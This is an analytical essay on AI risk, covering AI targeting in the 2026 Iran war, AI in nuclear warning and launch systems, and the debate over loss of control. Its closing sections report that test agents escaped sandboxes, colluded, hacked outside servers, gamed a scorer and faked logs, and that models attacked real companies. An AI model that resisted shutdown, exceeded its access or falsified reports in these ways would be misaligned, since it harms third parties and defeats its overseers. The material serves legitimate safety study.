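The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has tested some of this. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of Maven, the targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They add that an American corps using Maven had earlier matched, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

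That is one target every 86 seconds. Such a pace would have made cursory checks tempting, but it doesn't prove that the checks were cursory, because many people can check targets at the same time. Checking 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 person-hours, or 42 people working one 12-hour shift each. Planners also choose many of the targets for the start of a campaign well before it begins, although the information about those targets can then go out of date.

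One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in the strike.

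There is good evidence that American forces used Maven heavily in this war and that one of their strikes hit a school. The public does not know whether the software proposed the school as a target, whether it passed on an old record that a person had entered, or how closely anyone checked. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, says only that AI-enabled errors "may have led" to civilian deaths in Iran and Gaza. Amodei's point about the final decision doesn't settle the matter, because a reviewer who sees the same outdated record as the software has little chance of catching the mistake.

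Keating warns that similar errors in a conflict between the United States and China could have global consequences. The Iran war is weak evidence about how such a conflict would develop. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so an American mistake could not make it fear losing them or push it into using them. Its conventional forces were also far less able than China's to strike the United States. The war was already under way when the school was hit, so the error could not have started it. Two large forces of autonomous weapons did not fight each other, so the war did not test the flash-war argument. The war does show that an armed force will use AI to speed up targeting when it can, and that grave errors still get through when people formally make the decisions.

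### Three routes to nuclear use

A clash between nuclear powers could become catastrophic if a warning system falsely reported an attack. AI might contribute to such an error because there are so few real nuclear attacks to learn from. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a detection program largely on simulated data. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2025) adds that secrecy limits the data further, and that a program might mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack.

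Because real attacks are rare, even an excellent program would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it reviews 2,000 events a year and wrongly reports an attack in one of every 10,000 harmless ones, or about once every five years. If a real attack came once in 2,000 years on average, and the program always detected it, it would raise 400 false alarms for each true one. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, the program would have to misjudge fewer than one harmless event in four million. An officer who knows this should doubt any isolated alarm. In a severe crisis, however, a real attack is more likely, so the same alarm is more credible and officers are more likely to act on it.

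A state might also use nuclear weapons because it feared losing them. States usually guard against a surprise attack with a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive the attack and retaliate, such as missiles on trucks or submarines. Experts convened by RAND worried that AI, combined with more sensors, could lead some countries to believe these forces were no longer safe, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). China has more reason to worry than the United States because its stockpile is smaller, at about 600 warheads against roughly 3,700, according to RSIS. In Laird's scenario, a modern form of the danger Posen described, NATO sends swarms of drones against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, and Moscow fears for its nuclear forces.

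Horowitz doubts that AI would make such an attack feasible soon. The attacker would have to track nearly all the mobile launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, which makes it hard for them to follow submarines. Destroying every launcher would also be difficult. If a country had 100 launchers and an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At 99% for each launcher, that chance rises to 37%. In a real attack, the chances would not be independent, because one flaw in the launchers' concealment could expose them all.

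But a government can panic before its opponent is able to disarm it, because it can't inspect the opponent's software and may assume the worst. Horowitz expects governments that trust their second-strike forces to be more cautious about AI, and vulnerable ones such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. If he is right, American systems for tracking launchers could encourage other countries to adopt the kind of automation Washington least wants.

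An automated response is the most direct way for a machine's error to become a war. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most of them, Perimeter would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send out the order by rocket. Such a system can give leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they are sure of retaliation. But it can also start a war if it falsely detects an attack while communications are down.

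Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, but a machine that launches automatically under set conditions gives nobody a chance to reconsider. For the same reason, nobody could stop it if it wrongly detected those conditions.

### What stands in the way

No government is known to have given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that none is likely to, and Horowitz gives the main reason: leaders want to keep control over escalation. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi is narrower, covering only the decision itself.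 RSIS notes that the second Trump administration skipped its own review, which leaves current policy less clear.

Human launch authority is a strong barrier to an automated response, but it is much weaker against a false warning. A president who believes missiles are on their way can order a launch without breaking any rule about human control. Kimball therefore calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and also worries about commanders who, under pressure, must choose among responses written by software.

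Governments have also tended to show restraint when they lost machines rather than people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss. In March 2023 a Russian fighter brought down an American drone over the Black Sea by hitting its propeller. The United States protested and resumed its drone flights. But as in the earlier examples, leaders had time to consider what to do.

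More drones may also lead to more incidents. Attacking a machine seems low-risk, so states do it more readily, and each attack could go wrong. In RAND's wargame, for example, China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft, and the response killed Chinese sailors. If drones halved the chance that an incident led to deaths but tripled the number of incidents, the expected number of deadly incidents would rise by half.

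### The case that AI steadies crises

Some specialists think AI could make nuclear war less likely. In 1979 NORAD needed eight minutes to become confident that its screens were wrong. A program that compared data from every satellite and radar might have shown this within seconds, giving officials several more minutes to decide. Horowitz argues that faster detection could win back time lost to faster missiles and allow more careful thought. People also make errors because they are tired, angry or badly trained. Scharre sees a legitimate case for AI here, since nuclear forces must always work when a leader gives a valid order and never otherwise, and good software might help with both.

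AI could also help before a crisis begins. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that governments use it to explore how a wide range of crises might unfold, and to learn where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. This seems to be one of the safer uses, because people would have time to check the results for mistakes. It would still require models that behave sensibly in simulated crises, and many of those tested so far have not.

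The main objection to relying on AI for warning is that it might not use knowledge from outside the data, as Petrov did in 1983 when he rejected the alarm because of what he knew about the system and American strategy. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have taken such things into account. The objection is strong against the software of 1983 but weaker against a modern language model, which could be given the system's record of faults and asked whether the attack was plausible. But the model might give a different answer if asked again. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that programs built on fixed rules make consistent decisions that others can replicate. However, their rules cover only what their designers thought to include.

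Even a reliable program would help only if officials trusted it the right amount. Horowitz expects confidence in a new technology to start too high, fall too low after disappointments and settle near the right level with experience. Officers who trust a program too much may accept a false alarm, while those who trust it too little may ignore a correct report that there is no attack, as the crew of the Vincennes ignored correct data. Experience with nuclear warning is hard to get because there are no real attacks to learn from and developers keep replacing the software.

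Whether AI steadies a crisis also depends on its use. A program that helps officers recognise a false alarm makes both countries safer, whichever of them owns it. A program that tracks the other side's mobile missiles makes its owner feel safer and its opponent feel less safe. The two programs share much of their technology, since both have to pick out missiles in satellite images and radar data. Each country would therefore find it hard to verify the other's promise to use AI only for better warning.

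## The argument that a superintelligence could escape human control

In nearly all the military cases, a person could in principle stop the machine by rejecting its advice or switching it off. People who fear a rogue superintelligence think a system far more capable than its operators might prevent them from doing either. Nobody can test this directly, so the fear is based on an argument, and well-informed people disagree sharply about several of its steps.

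### Kinds of loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, reserves "loss of control" for severe cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The broader sense of the term covers any case in which the people responsible for a system cannot stop it promptly, and these cases vary widely in seriousness.

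Suppose an AI agent that tidies a company's files finds a password and starts changing a database it has no permission to open. Staff notice six hours later, cancel the password and restore the data from a backup. This is a contained breach, and no publicly known incident up to December 2026 went much further. Lasting resistance is far more serious because each attempt at correction removes only part of the problem. For example, a system might have copies on computers its owners cannot reach.

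People could lose control gradually without any AI system resisting them. Banks, hospitals and ministries might each give AI more of their decisions because it makes them better and more cheaply than people do. After twenty years, people might no longer have the skills or records to take the work back, even though every step was voluntary and every system followed its instructions. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from the active kind. An off switch would still work but be little help, because using it would shut down services that people could no longer run themselves.

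Human misuse of AI is a different problem from loss of control. Someone who orders an AI system to attack a power grid still controls it, and the remedy is to stop that person. The two problems can overlap, since someone might tell a system to resist all correction, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free. A practical test for loss of control, regardless of who is to blame, is whether the person who started the system could still stop it.

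Chinese usage also varies. The usual term, 失控, is an everyday word for things that have got out of hand. According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, the term has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It can mean that a thing no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. A driverless taxi that stops dead in traffic is out of control in the first sense, even though it is not pursuing any aim of its own.

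Officials and scholars use "control" to mean different things. *Technological trade-offs* reports that in a speech in early 2026 Xi raised the possibility of a technical loss of control over frontier AI, perhaps for the first time, along with problems such as data theft. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering discussed the risks of AI agents in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), but he described the models inside them as relying mainly on statistics to produce the most likely output. So a Chinese official who agrees that humans must keep control of AI may be thinking of unreliable software rather than a rogue superintelligence.

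Western writers do not agree on what "loss of control" means either. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that academics, AI companies and governments all now discuss the danger, and they re-examine what control is. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control as a matter of degree. This seems sensible now that laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 deal with it, because a company that must report a loss of control needs to know whether, for example, an AI system spending six hours in the wrong database counts as one.

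### From great ability to catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument for lasting resistance famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). It needs four premises:

1. People will build AI systems far above human ability.
2. Some of these systems will pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. Those systems will have a reason to avoid correction, and the ability to do so.
4. They will have the means to do catastrophic harm.

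*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the most careful version of the argument. It requires only a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands how power would help those plans. The system does not have to beat people at nearly everything. Carlsmith adds premises that the short version leaves out, including that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems and that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

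Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. A system that answers customers' questions has far fewer opportunities than an equally capable one that manages a cloud computing service, so the danger depends partly on deployment decisions that people have not yet made.

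### When such systems might arrive

The leaders of Google DeepMind expect human-level AI within a few years. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

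Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would improve itself so fast that it became better than any human expert. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave the most distant dates. It forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

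These dates are more than twenty years apart, partly because they refer to different milestones. A system could have all the ordinary human abilities and still be worse than an expert at specialized work such as tax law, so Legg's date of 2028 and the panel's date of 2050 could both be right. The panel also answered before AI's most striking mathematical results of the autumn. Legg and Hassabis see systems that outsiders don't, but they work for a company that gains from high expectations.

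Only Erdil's estimate for 2029 comes close to superintelligence. The time from human-level AI to superintelligence would depend mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a 2026 statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It warns that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

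The premise doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Most people now alive could expect to see one that arrived in 2050. But a later date means we can learn less from present systems, as Carlsmith notes, because the technology would have more time to change.

### How a system could get the wrong aim

An AI system can develop an unintended aim when its reward only roughly matches what its developers want. Carlsmith describes a system trained to play a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Rewards based on human judgment can have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

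A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not tell which one the agent had learned until they moved the coin.

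A superintelligence would presumably understand what its developers intended, but it might not pursue it, just as a tobacco lobbyist may know exactly what health officials want and still oppose it. Carlsmith thinks training could produce a system that behaves well because good behaviour earns rewards, but pursues something else when good behaviour doesn't earn them.

These examples show that developers often fail to give a system the aim they intended, but they don't show that such failures must become dangerous. People noticed the circling boat at once and could easily fix it. An AI system that sent electricity to one town and neglected another would do harm, but Carlsmith points out that it would not threaten humanity unless it also resisted repair. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in their feedback, and they say it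 is unclear whether current research on misalignment will be enough.

### Why very different aims favour the same steps

The most contested step in the argument is the inference that a system with a wrong aim would resist human control. Suppose a system has a task that takes 20 weeks, and each week there is a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down. If it leaves the off switch alone, its chance of finishing is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it could disable the switch without anyone noticing, its chance would be close to 100%. The calculation is the same for any task, whether designing a vaccine or trying to collect every chess game ever played.

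Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed several things that would help with almost any aim: staying in operation, keeping the aim unchanged, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The resulting hypothesis, which Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence, is that a capable planner with a problematic aim will by default tend to seek power, even without hatred of people or an instinct for survival, because power is useful for reaching that aim.

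In an OpenAI experiment, two teams of AI agents played hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The developers rewarded them only for hiding or finding, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders locked ramps away so the seekers couldn't use them. The result illustrates the argument only in a limited way, because the developers did nothing to discourage this behavior and the agents' planning was very simple.

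Critics dispute this inference. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that intelligent beings need not be conquerors, and cites women as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends heavily on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Pinker and the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun also argue that humans seek power because evolution favoured it, and that AI has no such history. This is a good answer to arguments based on human nature, but the off-switch calculation doesn't depend on human nature.

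A better objection is that training might produce systems that never consider plans to seize power. Developers penalise attempts to seize power when they see them, and most people don't consider murder as an option in daily life. Carlsmith accepts that this could work and would be very good news. But he doubts it is easy to build a system that understands the world well enough to plan brilliantly yet consistently overlooks one useful class of plans. He also says this inference is one of the points where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

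The calculation also depends on the system's abilities. If tampering with the switch carried a 95% chance of discovery and immediate shutdown, the chance of finishing the task would be about 5%, lower than the 12% from leaving the switch alone. A weak system with a wrong aim therefore has a reason to behave well. This is reassuring, but it makes the good behaviour of weak systems poor evidence about stronger ones. Carlsmith warns that a system with long-term aims might cooperate for years after its release, until resistance became worth the risk.

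Instrumental convergence is therefore more convincing as a claim about what would help a planner than as a prediction of what a trained system will do. It applies best to systems with ambitious, long-term goals. A system whose only goal is to answer a question correctly today would gain almost nothing from resources it could use next year.

### The ability to avoid correction

An AI system with a reason to resist human control is dangerous only if it is also able to resist. Bengio and colleagues describe the main abilities it would need as hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans in a complicated world, and continuing to run when people try to stop it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) states explicitly that much of this requires the system to be aware that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, since otherwise it could not behave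 differently when people were watching.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of these abilities but fell well short of what loss of control would require. Part of their evidence was that agents could reliably finish only some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. That evidence was soon out of date, since by December agents often completed jobs that take a person a day or more. The broader point still has force, because a rogue system would have to keep working while companies and governments tried to remove it, and programming jobs don't test that ability.

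Carlsmith thinks this contest separates the danger from an ordinary industrial accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't adapt to the cleanup, whereas a capable system with a wrong aim could respond to each countermeasure. But people would learn from early failures and have AI systems of their own to help. Whether that would be enough depends on how large the first serious failure was, and on whether people removed its causes or only the system that had failed.

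### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, examining nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

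Human extinction would be very difficult to cause. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if every nuclear weapon in the world were used. They considered disease a plausible threat, but isolated communities would make extinction much harder. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, although deliberate and much more extreme heating could be.

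The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as its objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks extinction could not happen by accident and would be immensely hard to bring about. But he considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

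The last requirement would be hard to meet, because AI runs on electricity and chips, and both depend on millions of workers. A system that killed those workers would soon stop running. A rogue AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until machines could replace them, but no similar reason to leave them in charge.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, distinguishes loss of control from extinction in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control of society in a similar way could decide later what to do with the population. The Observatory also objects that RAND studied only three means of extinction and had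 no reason to think a superintelligence would keep to them.

The Observatory is right that RAND's bar, extinction, is much higher than loss of control. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and other armies ended the occupation five years later. A rogue AI would start without soldiers and would have to hold power against everyone who wanted to remove it. The point about unknown means is fair but impossible to test, and the Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative. RAND's study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but it doesn't settle whether an AI could kill a tenth of humanity or take power permanently.

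### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider AI important, comparing it with electricity and the internet, but call it "normal" because they expect it to change society gradually and think people can stay in control without drastic measures or technical breakthroughs.

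They expect AI's effects to come slowly because an invention changes little until people use it. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, illustrates their three stages with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, and because mistakes in fields such as medicine are serious enough to keep everybody cautious. If that is right, society will adopt powerful AI gradually and can correct problems along the way.

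Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence turns directly into power. They argue that humans came to dominate the planet by accumulating tools, knowledge and institutions, rather than by having better brains than their ancestors of 50,000 years ago. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, sees this as the central dispute. People who fear superintelligence treat more capable systems as more powerful ones, so they concentrate on making sure the systems have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep capable systems from gaining power, mainly through institutions and regulation.

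Their last main argument is that control can come from many safeguards, so it doesn't require giving AI a perfect goal or relying on one person with an off switch. *AI as Normal Technology* lists audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified, and the rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. If so, a rogue system would have to get past a large part of the workforce.

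Layers of defence can be extremely effective if they fail for different reasons. Suppose five safeguards each miss a dangerous act 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 attempts. But if there is a 2% chance of a flaw that disables all five, the combined failure rate is about 2%, or 2,000 times higher. A company that used copies of one AI model to write its software, monitor it and audit the results might have such a flaw, and a superintelligence would be unusually good at finding it.

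Slow diffusion is a weaker defence against a rogue AI system than it seems. In the newsletter that grew out of the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about human attackers, but the point applies equally to an AI system acting by itself. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of AI, so the work that could produce a superintelligence faces fewer of the usual delays. Slow diffusion would still limit the damage, since an AI system has more trouble seizing a power grid that runs on old equipment and human operators.

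Some readers accept only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been ordinary so far, but he thinks AI carries unusual risks because its abilities can surprise even its developers. The essay *AI is not normal technology* also agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life.

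AI's progress in 2026 makes the premise about capability harder to dismiss. The strongest systems are already better at mathematics than nearly all humans. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because software can check a proof, testing it doesn't require a factory, and no opponent is trying to prevent it. Success in mathematics is therefore little evidence of whether AI could run an economy or overcome a government, and no evidence of whether its aims will be the intended ones.

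Economic evidence still fits the slow diffusion of AI quite well. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its growth rates over the previous two years. Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been more convincing about the economy than about the limits of AI's abilities. But a sudden loss of control could happen without first showing up in productivity figures.

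### Multiplying the premises

Critics also say that the argument depends on too many uncertain steps. If every step is necessary, the chance of catastrophe is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The table below uses invented numbers for a catastrophe by 2100. The last of its four rows covers actual harm, since a system could have the means to do harm and never use them.

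| Step, assuming the steps before it | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| People build systems far above human ability | 50% | 90% |
| Some pursue unintended aims | 30% | 80% |
| They have the reason and ability to avoid correction | 20% | 60% |
| They do catastrophic harm | 10% | 50% |
| **All four** | **0.3%** | **21.6%** |

The two people differ by at most a factor of five on any step, but by a factor of 72 on the result. Neither holds an extreme view, and the sceptic thinks superintelligence is as likely as not. Their totals are fairly close to the 0.12% and 20% that the opposing groups gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

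Carlsmith did the same exercise for 2070. He gave a 65% chance that the relevant systems would be feasible, 80% that there would be strong incentives to build them, and 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive. Multiplied together, these come to about 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so his remaining premises must have had a combined probability of about 25%. A year later he had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

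Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of the premises can make the estimate too low. People hesitate to give any premise more than 90%, and ten premises at 90% multiply to only 35%, so splitting the argument into more premises can lower the estimate. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false, which makes the product a lower bound.

The steps are also connected, which is easy to forget. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling advanced AI is very hard. If it is hard, each of the last three steps has an 80% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The chance that all three happen is the average of 0.8^3 and 0.1^3, or about 26%. Someone who estimated each step separately would give each a 45% chance and multiply them to get about 9%, understating the risk by nearly two-thirds.

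The probability estimates themselves remain unreliable. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises a deeper objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound foundation. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to use instead. Carlsmith calls his own estimates unstable and admits that he discusses them mostly with people who already worry about AI.

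The multiplication is more useful for locating disagreements than for settling them. The believer and the sceptic in the table disagree most about whether a system that escaped correction would cause a catastrophe, which no experiment can safely test. They also disagree about whether AI systems will acquire unintended aims and resist correction, but researchers can look for early forms of both in existing systems.

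## Whether the behaviour of present systems supports the argument

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic were being tested when they broke into computers belonging to people unconnected with the tests, which nobody had told them to do. These incidents are the best evidence so far about unintended aims and resistance to correction, because they happened on the real internet and the testers kept each model's chain of thought, the notes it writes between actions.

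### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, known as the flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never intended to release.

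Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. On 8 July an agent that had judged its own task impossible began leaving messages where other agents could read them, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks. They then read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but much of the agents' activity over the next week was an attempt to get around it.

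Agents used previously unknown security flaws to reach the internet and search Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for material about the test. Between 10 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied some internal data and four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

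Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It told the police before it knew the source, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), and it published an account on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on a Hugging Face server. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and told the public the next day.

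OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. Its technical report dates the first sign to 8 May, when an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get online and failed. Within days other agents were leaving each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw part of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used an internal service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand what the agents' messages meant. The next day agents had a new message board.

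The immediate harm was limited, though Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

### What OpenAI and METR concluded about the cause

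On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI names four patterns in the models' behaviour. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend, like the boat that circled for points. The others are persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' aims. Training probably encouraged some of this. In one training task, an agent meant to recreate a program copied the original instead and received a high reward. The 198 unsolved tasks also mattered a great deal, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that set.

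One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Others refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI also blames its own inadequate precautions. It had software that reads models' working notes for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

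The METR and Redwood investigators found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some tried to edit logs. More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, although the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot and were only trials of the method. Greenblatt concludes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is only slightly reassuring, because a log that an agent falsifies to fool a scorer will also mislead any person who relies on it.

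These conclusions about cause are provisional. The investigation covered almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts with AI models, including one responsible for some of the bad behaviour. That would be a fatal weakness if the models were secretly cooperating, but nothing published suggests that they were hiding a larger plan. METR itself wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

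### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, and in September it added a fourth that it had missed in its first search. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then stopped when it found that the internet was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it had no way to abandon its task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published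 a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described these cases as something close to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that reading. Researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the task, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and describes the willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task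 as recklessness.

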